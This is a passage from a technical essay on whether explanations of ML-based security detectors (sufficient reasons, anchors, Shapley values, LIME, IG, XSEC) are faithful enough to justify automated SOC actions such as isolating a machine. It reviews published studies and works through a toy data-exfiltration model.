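One way to shorten an explanation is to allow exceptions. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call a set S δ-relevant if

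P( f(y) = f(x) | y agrees with x on S ) ≥ δ

where y is a random input. They assume that the features are independent and that each is true half the time. On that assumption, volume alone fixes the toy verdict with probability 0.75, because the destination is familiar and the hour ordinary in a quarter of cases. It would fail a bar of 0.95.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption. If destination and hour are each true 90% of the time, volume alone fixes the verdict with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, which passes. If each is true only 5% of the time, which is probably closer to an office network, the probability falls to about 0.10. The model and the case are the same in all three calculations. A SOC that requires explanations to reach 0.95 therefore has to specify the background data too, or a vendor could pass by choosing data that raises the probability.

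The probability also applies only to random traffic, and attackers don't choose their traffic at random. An attacker who knows the rule can send the stolen data to a familiar destination at noon and fall in the remaining 1% every time.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) made the idea practical for any model that a program can query. An anchor is an if-then rule that is true of the case and preserves the verdict with at least a chosen probability (0.95 in the paper's examples) across altered copies of the case. For the review "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the words "not" and "bad", which together almost guarantee that the paper's model will call the review positive. The program starts with an empty rule. It samples altered copies to estimate which added condition would best preserve the verdict, adds that condition, and repeats until it is confident that the rule reaches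 the chosen probability. Among the rules that do, the best is the one with the widest coverage, meaning that it applies to the largest share of inputs. In a user study, people with anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more accurately, and with less effort, than people with linear explanations like LIME's or with no explanations.

Because the program works from samples, it can be wrong about whether a rule passes. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) computed anchors for 100 cases from a German credit dataset with the threshold at 0.9, and 14 of the anchors fell below it. By default the method gives only 90% confidence that a rule passes, so about ten failures would have been unsurprising. Their own procedure passed in all 100 cases, but it examines every subset of features, and 50 features have more than a quadrillion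 subsets.

The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the model gives the verdict when the cited facts hold. The same paper also defines the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the cited facts hold when the model gives the verdict. A rule can do well on one and badly on the other, as the toy model shows.

| Facts cited | Sufficiency, all features true half the time | Sufficiency, destination and hour true 90% of the time | Necessity, all features true half the time |
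|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Destination | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Destination and hour | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Volume and destination | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Volume and destination together guarantee a flag, but a third of all flags arise without that combination. An analyst asking why this machine set off an alarm needs a high sufficiency figure, while an engineer asking how many of last month's alarms had the same cause needs the necessity figure.

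### A different measure with the same name

Language researchers use "sufficiency" differently. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Its sufficiency score is the model's probability for its answer on the full text minus its probability on the cited passages alone. A model that is 97% confident with the full text and 90% confident with only the cited passages scores 0.07. A lower score is better, unlike with the probability of sufficiency. The benchmark's comprehensiveness score measures how far the probability falls when only the cited passages are removed, so a higher score is better.

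DeYoung and colleagues also scored randomly chosen passages as a baseline. On movie reviews, the sufficiency score was 0.093 for the words LIME selected and 0.330 for random ones, so LIME's selections accounted for much of the verdict.

A perfect ERASER score doesn't guarantee the model's verdict, because the score only tests what happens when the rest of the input is deleted. A sufficient reason has to produce the same verdict whatever the rest of the input contains. Suppose a model flags all large transfers except those to the company's own backup server. If a tester deletes the destination and keeps the volume, the model still flags the transfer, so volume gets a perfect score of 0. But volume isn't a sufficient reason, because the model wouldn't flag the same transfer to the backup server. A SOC that reads "high sufficiency" in a product description should ask which of these measures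 the vendor used.

### Whether Shapley values show what matters

Shapley values aren't meant to guarantee anything, but people often read them as a list of what mattered. They work well on the toy model, where volume, the one necessary feature, gets the largest share. With every feature true half the time, the model flags 0.375 of random inputs. Learning that the volume is high raises the expected output by 0.375 if volume comes first, and by 0.5 if it comes second or third. Volume's share is the average over all orders, 0.458. Destination and hour get 0.083 each.

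Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that this agreement can't be relied on. Earlier critics mostly objected to practical tools, which only approximate Shapley values, but Huang and Marques-Silva object to the exact values. They compare these values with logical relevance, where a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason. They conclude that if Shapley values can rank features in the wrong order, nobody should trust them as explanations.

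A small change to the toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose the model also flags small transfers if the destination is new and the hour is ordinary, to catch theft disguised as office work. Nothing changes for large transfers, and the workstation's sufficient reasons are still {volume, destination} and {volume, hour}. The Shapley values, however, are now 0.375 for volume, 0.125 for destination and exactly 0 for hour. The hour's value is zero because an unusual hour raises the expected output by 0.25 when only the volume is known and lowers it by 0.25 when only the destination is known, and these effects cancel. If the destination had been familiar, the hour would have decided whether the model flagged the transfer, but an analyst would naturally take the zero to mean that the hour played no part.

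An irrelevant feature can also have the Shapley value of largest magnitude. Suppose another model flags every transfer from a machine that isn't registered for backups, and flags a transfer from a registered machine only if volume, destination and hour are all suspicious. The workstation is registered and all three are suspicious. Its registration is irrelevant, because the model would flag the transfer with or without it. Yet registration gets a Shapley value of −0.27, which is larger in magnitude than the 0.23 that each of the three relevant features gets.

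The best defence of Shapley values is that they measure something else. Watson and colleagues prove that a Shapley value is a feature's contribution to the probability of sufficiency, averaged over all the sets of features it could join. On that reading, −0.27 is correct because registration usually counts against a flag, and here the other features outweighed it. This seems a good answer to the registration example, but it helps less with the zero, because a feature that the model never uses also gets zero, and an analyst can't tell the two apart.

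*Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) points out that many features can be relevant at once, so relevance may be too weak a standard for ranking them. In the original toy model, all three features are relevant, although volume plainly matters most. Huang and Marques-Silva have shown that a Shapley ranking can't replace a sufficient reason, but they haven't shown that it is useless for other purposes.

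A Shapley ranking is the wrong tool for premise 2, though. On credit and spam data, Watson and colleagues compared the top one to nine features by SHAP with the best set of the same size that their own procedure found. SHAP's sets had a lower probability of sufficiency at every size. The comparison somewhat favored their procedure, which searches for sets that score high on that measure, but it does show that the features with the largest Shapley values needn't be the ones that together guarantee the verdict.

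### Features that constrain each other

Condition 1 covers every input that agrees with the case on S, including inputs that can't occur. A packet can't use both TCP and UDP, two alternative protocols for carrying data, but a dataset may store them as separate yes-or-no columns. Suppose a model flags a transfer if the TCP column is true, the UDP column is false and the volume is high. The only sufficient reason for a flag contains all three features, although UDP is needed only to rule out inputs where both columns are true, which can't occur.

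*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) deals with this by adding the known constraints to the definition, so a reason has to hold only for inputs that can occur. In the example, {TCP, volume} is then enough, because TCP rules out UDP. The paper also shows how to convert a problem with constraints into one without them, so existing algorithms still work.

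In security, an engineer writing the constraints can easily mistake unusual inputs for impossible ones. Ordinary software never sends a TCP packet flagged to both open and close a connection, but some attackers' scanning tools do. If the engineer lists that combination as impossible, the proof will exclude, without warning, the traffic the SOC most wants to know about.

Dependence between features also distorts the probabilistic versions. The figure of 0.75 for volume was calculated as if destination and hour vary independently. If this company's machines contact new destinations at every unusual hour and at no other time, the two features are always true or false together and the figure drops to 0.50. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues fix the anchor's features and copy all the other values from a single real row. This preserves the dependence among the copied features, but it can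 still combine a fixed TCP value with the rest of a UDP row.

Missing data is another difficulty. *ReasonX* (2026), a paper on a tool for querying explanations, notes that sufficient reasons are undefined for a case with unknown values, because different ways of filling the gaps may lead to different verdicts. If a sensor failed to record the destination, the SOC can't obtain a sufficient reason until somebody supplies or assumes a destination.

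### What it costs to compute them

For a single decision tree, a program can check whether a set of features is sufficient in time proportional to the size of the tree, according to *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), so eliminating features one at a time quickly finds a sufficient reason. Finding the sufficient reason with the fewest features is much harder, even for a single tree.

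Detection products often combine many trees. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that a program can find a sufficient reason in polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed, but the problem is hard in general when that number can grow. Tools do better in practice than this suggests. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) compared two tools under a time limit. PyXAI found a sufficient reason for every random-forest case, and the paper's own tool found one for 57.7%. On XGBoost, a popular way of building boosted trees, PyXAI completed every case and the paper's tool completed 20.8%, though these explanations were of a related type called "tree-specific". *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) tried something harder, translating whole forests into a logical form from which a program can list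 all the reasons for a verdict. Its method translated forests of at least 50 trees on 12 of 19 datasets.

Guaranteed explanations are much harder to compute for neural networks. Ignatiev and colleagues' 2018 program usually needed less than a second per case on datasets with up to 32 features. On images of 784 pixels, with a network of only 15 or 20 neurons in its hidden layer, it took 53 seconds on average to find an explanation, and it never found a smallest one within an hour. The QNET response took 128 seconds from detection to isolation, so another 53 seconds might be acceptable there, but in the ransomware example the company would lose 5,300 files in that time.

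Recent work reduces the number of questions for the solver, or makes each one easier:

- *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) merges neurons that behave alike and works on the smaller network. Any set of features that it proves sufficient there is also sufficient for the original.
- *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) needs one query for a whole explanation, where the rival program VeriX needs one per feature. Its explanations are of a different type, however, and its run time rises more steeply than VeriX's as networks get deeper.
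- *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) handles networks that score each feature separately and add up the scores. The toy model could take this form, with two points for volume, one each for destination and hour, and a flag at three. For such models, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

All methods for producing these guaranteed explanations depend on verification queries, which "do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models", according to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*.

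Feature attributions often take less time to compute than explanations that guarantee the verdict, but they can still be slow. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) timed TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for trees, on models that detect intrusions into networks of connected devices. In batches of 5,000 cases, TreeSHAP took about 0.3 milliseconds per case for XGBoost and 140 milliseconds for a random forest. The random forest batch took almost 12 minutes, so a SOC could easily build up a backlog of explanations for its automated actions.

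Checking an explanation is far easier than finding the best one. Wäldchen and colleagues show that finding the smallest δ-relevant set is infeasible in general, and that no fast algorithm can get reasonably close to the smallest size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. But a program can test a proposed set by holding the cited features fixed, drawing the others from background data and counting how often the verdict stays the same. If it stays the same in all of 300 independent draws, the SOC can be 95% confident that the true probability of this is at least 0.99 for that background, because a set with a lower probability would pass less than 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Most detection models are fast enough to run 300 more times before the SOC isolates a machine.

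### A guaranteed verdict can still be false

Even an exact sufficient reason normally guarantees only the label. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) explains that such reasons are correct with respect to the class the model outputs, so the score behind it may vary. The workstation scored 0.97 against a threshold of 0.90. Its sufficient reason guarantees a score above 0.90, but if the playbook isolates machines only above 0.95, the same reason doesn't guarantee isolation. The SOC would need a sufficient reason for a score above 0.95, which may require more features.

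The guarantee also applies to only one model. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on American congressional votes and found a sufficient reason for each network's classification of the same voting record as Republican. The four reasons ranged from three votes to five, and no two were the same. Each was correct for its own network, so none could be the reason why that member of Congress was a Republican.

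The proof also doesn't show whether the verdict is true, which is a question for premise 3. McAfee's signature match was a sufficient reason for its verdict, and it guaranteed the same false verdict on many machines.

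## Whether a post-hoc explanation reports what the model did

As the hosting-provider example showed, a set of features can guarantee a verdict even if the model never used those features. So premise 1 needs a separate test of whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what determined the verdict. Reading the explanation isn't enough, because a false one can sound as sensible as a true one. Researchers test faithfulness by experimenting on the model, mostly by deleting features or rerunning the explanation method.

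### The deletion test

If an explanation lists the features that mattered most, taking them away should change the score a lot. The test has four steps:

1. Rank the case's features by the importance that the explanation gives them.
2. Remove the top k, often by setting them to zero.
3. Run the model on the altered case and record its score for the original verdict.
4. Repeat with a larger k and see how quickly the score falls.

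Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, call the score in step 3 the descriptive accuracy:

DA_k(x) = f(x with its k most important features set to 0)

Despite the name, lower is better. Suppose two methods explain the workstation's score of 0.97. Method A ranks volume first, then destination, then hour. Method B ranks the hour first, then the source port, then volume. With invented scores, the test might go like this:

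| Features deleted | Score, method A's ranking | Score, method B's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Top 1 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Top 2 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Top 3 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

Over the three deletions, the score averages 0.15 for A and 0.73 for B, so A's explanation is more faithful. Researchers usually plot the scores and report the area under the curve, which is much the same as this average.

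The test can fail when a verdict has two independent causes, as in the hosting-provider model. If a tester deletes volume, destination and hour, the model still flags the transfer because of the provider. If the tester deletes the provider instead, the model's second check flags the transfer anyway. The score doesn't fall in either case, so the true explanation does as badly as the false one. Verdicts with more than one cause are probably common in security, since an attack often leaves several signs at once.

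A more familiar objection is that deleting a feature can create inputs unlike any in the model's training data. If a tester sets the workstation's volume to zero but leaves its packet count at 40,000, the result describes an impossible transfer. The model's score may then fall because the input is strange, not because volume mattered. The severity of this problem depends on the data. For example, deleting the feature "asks permission to send text messages" from a phone app still leaves an ordinary app.

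One remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) discuss in *How Good is your Explanation?* The tester retrains the model without the deleted features and measures how much worse it gets. This solves the problem of strange inputs, but the test now measures a different model. If packet count carries almost the same information as volume, the retrained model will use packet count and do just as well, which would wrongly suggest that the original ignored volume. Retraining also requires access to the model, which people who use post-hoc explanations often lack, as Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) note in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*.

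Fel and colleagues add that the choice of replacement value can favour a method that uses the same value internally. They also point out that an explanation can be highly faithful to a model that guesses at random, so even a perfect result establishes premise 1 but not that the model's reasons are good.

### The stability test

Some methods, including LIME, start from randomly altered copies of the case, so two runs can give different explanations of the same verdict. To measure this, a tester runs the method several times and compares the k most important features from each run. If T_i and T_j are the top features in runs i and j, the overlap is

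IS(i, j) = |T_i ∩ T_j| / k

Suppose k is 3. The first run lists volume, destination and hour, the second lists volume, hour and port, and the third lists volume, destination and packet count. The first run shares two of its three features with each of the others, and the second and third share only volume, so the overlaps are 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33, and their average is 0.56.

A tester should compare such a figure with chance. Two random choices of k features out of d have an average overlap of k/d, so a method that picked ten of 38 features at random would score about 0.26 on average.

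Low stability is a good reason to distrust an explanation. If running the method again would produce a different list, the list depends as much on the random copies as on the model. But high stability is only weak evidence that an explanation reports what the model did, because a method that always listed the first three columns of the data would be perfectly stable.

### Six methods on four security systems

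Before Warnecke and colleagues' study, most work on explanation methods had dealt with images and text. They proposed six criteria for security:

- descriptive accuracy, measured by the deletion test;
- sparsity, meaning that only a few features get much importance, so that an analyst can read them all;
- completeness, meaning that the method gives a usable explanation for every possible input;
- stability across runs;
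- efficiency, meaning that the explanation arrives without holding up the analyst's work;
- robustness against an adversary.

They rebuilt four published systems based on neural networks. Drebin+ detects Android malware from features such as the permissions an app requests, and DAMD detects it from the app's raw instructions. Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files, and VulDeePecker finds vulnerabilities in source code.

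Of the six explanation methods, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA need only the model's outputs. LEMNA was designed for security and fits a mixture of several weighted sums, while LIME fits only one. The other three methods use the network's internal parameters. Gradients measures how fast the score changes as each feature changes. Integrated Gradients (IG) adds up those rates along a path from a baseline, such as an input of all zeros, to the actual case. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score among the neurons of the last layer, then the layer before, and so on back to the features, keeping the total the same at each layer.

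The table gives averages over the four systems.

| Method | Score after deletion (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Stability | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| IG | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |

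IG and LRP perform best, and Warnecke and colleagues recommend them. The deletion test may have helped IG a little, because it set features to zero and IG often uses zero as its baseline. But their versions of LIME and SHAP also set features to zero, so this can't explain all of IG's lead over them.

The averages hide large differences between systems. On Mimicus+, LIME's deletion score was 0.257, close to IG's 0.206. On DAMD it was 0.919 against IG's 0.499, so deleting the instructions that LIME ranked highest hardly affected the verdict. Stability on DAMD was even worse, with two SHAP runs on the same app sharing, on average, less than one of their top 50 instructions.

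The methods that need only the model's outputs also failed on completeness. They compare altered copies that the model labels malicious with copies it labels benign, so they need some of each. In Drebin+, only 31% of benign apps had at least 5% of their altered copies labeled malicious, and for one benign app SHAP gave every feature an importance of zero. This matters less for automated actions, which follow malicious verdicts, than for an analyst who wants to know why the model missed an attack.

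On robustness, an adversary can manipulate explanations, and Warnecke and colleagues rated all six methods weak.

Their recommendation is hard to follow for a SOC that buys its detector, because vendors rarely share the network's parameters. For such cases they suggest training a copy on the detector's outputs and explaining the copy. On Drebin+, the explanations of the copies shared about seven of their top ten features with LRP's explanation of the original, and on Mimicus+ between five and six. They call this a good alternative to methods like LIME, and it may be, but three to five of the ten features shown to an analyst would still not be in the original's top ten.

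### Tests on intrusion detectors and real alerts

Kumar and Thing (2024), in *Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested explanations of four detectors that watch network traffic. One tool they used, TRUSTEE, explains a whole detector by training a decision tree to imitate it. They measured the tree's fidelity by R², which is 1 if the tree reproduces the detector's outputs exactly, 0 if it does no better than always guessing their average, and negative if it does worse.

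| Detector | R², full tree, Mirai data | R², pruned tree, Mirai data | R², full tree, CICIDS-2017 data | R², pruned tree, CICIDS-2017 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.786 | 0.721 | 0.843 | 0.919 |
| ENIDrift | 0.715 | about 0 | 0.929 | 0.530 |
| HELAD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HorusEye | −1.365 | about 0 | −0.956 | −0.018 |

The full tree for Kitsune on the Mirai data had 133,377 nodes, too many for anyone to read. Pruning cut it to 37 nodes with surprisingly little loss of fidelity. For ENIDrift and HorusEye, pruning on the same data left a single node, so the tree gives the same answer for all traffic.

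Stability had little to do with faithfulness in these results. TRUSTEE's explanations of HorusEye were perfectly stable (1.000), although the tree imitated HorusEye worse than a constant guess would. Stability was lower, at 0.833, for Kitsune, the detector that TRUSTEE explained best on the Mirai data.

SHAP's stability for Kitsune was 0.933 in Kumar and Thing's study, while its best result in Warnecke and colleagues' study was 0.440. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Kumar and Thing averaged SHAP's values over many cases before ranking the features, which removes much of the randomness. Their figure concerns what Kitsune generally relies on, but a SOC about to isolate one workstation needs an explanation of a single case. They also conclude that TRUSTEE is more stable than SHAP, although in their results SHAP was at least as stable on every detector where they ran both.

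Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, trained a neural network to sort real alerts from the SOC at Tallinn University of Technology into important and irrelevant. The network classified about 99.6% of the test alerts correctly, and the researchers compared four explanation methods on 2,000 of them.

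Their main faithfulness measure is a variation on deletion. It replaces random groups of features with a baseline value and computes the correlation between each group's total importance in the explanation and how much the model's output changed. If one group has a total importance of 0.6 and another 0.3, replacing the first should change the output about twice as much.

DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, had an average correlation of 0.756. LIME had 0.421, SHAP 0.396 and IG 0.176. IG, which came last, is one of the two methods that Warnecke and colleagues recommend. They had left DeepLIFT out of their own comparison because they considered it closely related to IG, yet the two methods' scores were the furthest apart here. The two studies used different models, data and measures, and any of these could account for the reversal. A SOC can't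 assume that a method's ranking in one study will hold for another detector.

DeepLIFT's scores also vary a lot from alert to alert, with a mean of 0.756 and a standard deviation of 0.268. An analyst who knows only the mean doesn't know whether the explanation for a given alert is good.

Kalakoti and colleagues also checked the explanations against five features that the SOC's analysts considered most useful. DeepLIFT again did best, ranking an average of 68% of them at the top. This is a poor test of faithfulness, although Kalakoti and colleagues treat the result as a sign of reliability. If the network had learned to rely on a poor feature, a faithful explanation would list that feature and score lower for it.

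### An explanation built into the model

All of these methods work backwards from a finished verdict. Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, built a model called XSEC that produces its explanation from the same quantities that it uses for the verdict:

1. During training, XSEC learns a set of masks. Each mask keeps a small group of features, such as volume and destination, and sets the rest to zero.
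2. A neural network converts each group into a list of numbers.
3. XSEC measures how similar each list is to a learned prototype, which represents a typical pattern for one class, such as malicious traffic.
4. A final layer turns the similarities into a verdict.
5. For the explanation, XSEC takes the best-matching prototypes of the winning class. Each feature's importance is the sum of the similarities for the masks that include it.

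If the mask {volume, destination} has a similarity of 3 and the mask {volume, hour} has 2, then volume gets 5, destination 3 and hour 2.

This design supplies a kind of evidence that LIME can't. If no mask includes the source port, an analyst can tell without an experiment that the port can't have affected the verdict. This holds strictly only if the masks are exactly 0 or 1, which the training encourages but doesn't force. The explanation is still partial. An analyst can see that the neural network in step 2 received volume and destination together, but not how it combined them, because the network is as opaque as any other. The verdict also depends on prototypes that the explanation leaves out, including those of the losing class.

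So XSEC's explanations still need testing, and Shreekumar and colleagues ran three tests on five datasets. In the first, they kept the top features and randomised the rest, which should preserve the verdict. In the second, they copied the top features into a case of another class, which should transfer the verdict. In the third, they randomised only the top features, which should change the verdict. XSEC did best on the first test on three datasets and was competitive on most of the others. Occlusion, a method that alters features and records how the output changes, did best on the third test, as expected, because its procedure is nearly the same as the test's.

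XSEC did better overall than ProtoPNet and a Transformer, two other models with built-in explanations, so building in an explanation does not guarantee that it is faithful. The comparison is a little unfair to ProtoPNet, which the researchers had to adapt because it was originally designed for images.

XSEC had a perfect stability score of 1.0 on every dataset, while LIME's scores ranged from 0.116 to 0.560. A score of 1.0 means that the same trained model, given the same input, always gives the same explanation. This helps investigations because two analysts who open the same alert will see the same reasons. XSEC scored 1.0 because its procedure has no randomness. Six other methods, including IG and Occlusion, also scored 1.0.

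Shreekumar and colleagues give the best demonstration of how little stability proves. They retrained XSEC several times, each time leaving out one part of the training objective, and every version kept a stability of 1.0, even where faithfulness got worse. One version, trained to detect phishing websites, scored 1.0 even though it had learned masks of all zeros and gave every feature an importance of zero in every case.

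The score also doesn't cover retraining, which vendors do regularly. Fel and colleagues propose testing this by training several models on different parts of the same data and comparing their explanations for the same case. Two models' explanations should be similar if both classify the case correctly and differ if only one does. Fel and colleagues tested this on images, but Shreekumar and colleagues didn't try it on XSEC. A SOC that relies on XSEC's explanations would have no evidence that a retrained version explains the same alert in the same way.

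Shreekumar and colleagues say that XSEC's explanations reduce accuracy very little, but the increase in false positives is less trivial. On PDF malware, XSEC wrongly flagged 0.70% of benign files, compared with 0.10% for an ordinary neural network. On phishing, the figures were 7.10% and 3.80%. The PDF percentages represent only about seven files and one file, so the true ratio is uncertain. Still, when nearly all cases are benign, even a small rise in the false positive rate can mean many more wrongly isolated machines, and faithful explanations of those false alarms do little to make up for the harm.

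### When methods disagree

A SOC without XSEC may try several post-hoc methods on the same verdict and find that they list different features. Krishna and colleagues call this the disagreement problem. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Most counted it as a conflict if the methods differed on the top features, their order, or whether a feature raised or lowered the score. The basic measure, feature agreement, uses the same overlap formula as the stability test, but compares two methods instead of two runs of one method.

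They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. There's little reason to expect a security analyst on a night shift to do better.

Some disagreement between explanation methods is harmless because they measure different things. Gradient methods measure the effect of a tiny change to the case, while SHAP compares the case with a background set of other cases. A feature can matter a great deal on one measure and hardly at all on the other, and both results can be correct. But the analyst sees both as a list headed "most important features", which hides the difference.

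An example from Warnecke and colleagues shows how hard it can be to choose between explanations. VulDeePecker correctly flagged a short program that copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. IG gave importance to the line that fills the source of the data, while LIME gave importance to the line that does the copying and treated IG's line as evidence against a vulnerability. A programmer would naturally trust LIME because the mistake is in the copying line, but the network may have flagged the program for a bad reason that IG reported correctly. The methods' average deletion scores on this system don't show which explanation is more faithful either, because they were almost identical, at 0.571 for LIME and 0.574 for IG. The sensible course is to run the deletion test on this particular program.

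Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are faithful to the model. Kumar and Thing measured what share of the features in TRUSTEE's tree also appeared among SHAP's top features. The share was zero for ENIDrift and 0.167 for Kitsune. It was highest, at 0.381, for HorusEye, the detector that TRUSTEE had failed to imitate.

### What attribution scores can't reveal

Better software won't remove all of these problems, because some of them are mathematical. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a paper that appeared in the journal PNAS in 2024, prove a limit on methods with two properties. The first is completeness, which here has nothing to do with Warnecke and colleagues' criterion of the same name. It means that the attributions φ add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output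 over a set of baseline examples X:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_p = f(x) − E[f(X)]

The second property, linearity, applies when the model just adds up a separate function of each feature. Each feature's attribution must then be what it would be if that feature were considered alone. SHAP and IG have both properties, and people often cite such properties as reasons to trust these methods.

The problem arises even in a model whose only feature is transfer volume. Suppose the workstation sent 6 gigabytes, the baseline is 0 gigabytes, and two such models both score the baseline at 0.05 and the workstation at 0.97. In the first model, the score rises steadily with volume. In the second, it peaks at 5 gigabytes and is already falling at 6, perhaps because the training data contained many huge but harmless backups. Completeness requires the attribution for volume to be 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.92 in both. An analyst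 who sees 0.92 will assume that a slightly larger transfer would have scored higher, but in the second model it would have scored lower.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the analyst's question as a statistical test between two possibilities, for example that the score rises with a feature near this case or that it falls. They show that no test based only on the attributions is reliably better than guessing. If a test is guaranteed to recognise at least 90% of rising models, it can be guaranteed to recognise no more than 10% of falling ones, which is no better than answering "rising" at random 90% of the time.

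The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the case, or at least take more than a few values. A yes-or-no feature such as "new destination" is outside the theorem.
- The baseline includes examples that differ from the case by more than the change in question.
- The model could have taken almost any shape away from the case. Neural networks of reasonable size can, but linear models can't.

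This rules out two common inferences: that a positive attribution means increasing the feature would increase the score, and that a zero attribution means the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made the second inference, concluding from Shapley values close to zero that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the results.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and a SOC's detector may be nothing like the models in the proof. The theorem doesn't show that SHAP is wrong about any particular detector, and SHAP's values remain a correct division of the score under SHAP's own rules. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. Anyone who relies on the inference therefore needs a reason to think that their own detector is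 an exception.

Several questions about a model's behavior can still be answered. For a linear model, most attribution methods give the right answer. For a very small change to the case, the gradient is enough. For anything else, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model many times to answer it. If an analyst wants to know whether a 5-gigabyte transfer would also have raised an alarm, the best method is to run the model on a 5-gigabyte transfer. This takes little computation for one feature but much more when the question covers many combinations of features.

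*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result, which applies to very simple models. If even one group of features is correlated, a separate number for each feature can't represent the model correctly. The paper proposes scoring groups of features together, so volume and packet count would share one score. Network data has many such correlated pairs, so this may be a bigger problem for a SOC than the strange shapes in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof.

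### No number for "faithful enough"

None of these studies gives a figure above which an explanation is faithful enough to act on. Warnecke and colleagues call a method stable if its overlap between runs exceeds 1 − ε for some small ε, but they don't give ε a value. Kumar and Thing advise practitioners to consider only detectors whose fidelity is above "a certain minimum threshold", but they don't specify the threshold. Kalakoti and colleagues report highly significant differences between methods, with DeepLIFT doing better than the others on most measures, but this doesn't show that its explanations are faithful enough to act on.

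A stability score from one study wouldn't be reliable elsewhere. Warnecke and colleagues and Shreekumar and colleagues both measured the stability of LIME's top ten features on about 10,000 PDF files with 135 features each. One study got 0.446 and the other 0.116, barely above the 0.074 expected by chance. They trained different networks and prepared the data differently, so LIME would have met a threshold of 0.4 in one study but not in the other. Even a high overlap could be misleading, because the formula ignores order, and two runs can share all of their top ten features but rank a different one first.

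The evidence does support some grounds for rejecting an explanation:

- An imitation of the detector has an R² of zero or less.
- The overlap between runs is no better than chance.
- Deleting the listed features lowers the score no more than deleting the same number of random ones.

An explanation that fails any of these tests gives a SOC no reason to believe premise 1, though a failed deletion test could also mean that the verdict had two independent causes. Passing all three is only the minimum, and how much more an explanation must show depends on what the SOC will do with it. An engineer who uses explanations to look for flaws in a detector can tolerate some wrong ones, because the errors tend to show up over many cases. An automated action affects one machine based on one explanation, so the SOC has to run the deletion test on that case before acting, even if explanations did well on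 average on last year's data.

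## Whether the model's reasons are evidence of an attack

Suppose the deletion test makes the SOC confident that volume, destination and hour produced the workstation's score. The SOC still doesn't know whether those facts suggest a theft, which is premise 3. It can't check this by studying the model, because the answer depends on how often the same facts occur on nights with a theft and on nights without one.

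### The likelihood ratio

The standard measure of how strongly a fact E supports the hypothesis of an attack is the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(E | attack) / P(E | no attack)

A fact the model gives as a reason is evidence of an attack if it is more common in attacks than in harmless activity. If it is less common, it is evidence against an attack, and if it is equally common, it isn't evidence either way. Suppose a large transfer to a new destination at night appears in 60% of data thefts and on 3% of harmless nights. The ratio of these rates is 0.60 / 0.03 = 20, so seeing such a transfer multiplies the odds of an attack by 20. An attack may still be unlikely if thefts are rare enough.

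A vendor might advertise that its pattern appears in 60% of thefts, but we can't tell whether the pattern is evidence of theft without also knowing how often it appears on harmless nights. The statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities the weight of evidence. According to *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019), he proved that it is, up to a constant factor, the only measure with three properties: it depends only on those two probabilities, it determines the new probability of an attack when combined with the old one, and the weights of successive facts add up.

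To combine the facts in an explanation correctly, an analyst has to weigh each one given the facts already counted. Suppose high volume is 10 times as likely in an attack as in normal traffic, and so is a high packet count. The two together are only about 10 times as likely, not 100, because nearly every large transfer has many packets and the packet count adds almost nothing once the volume is known. An explanation that lists both therefore provides little more evidence of an attack than one that lists only the volume.

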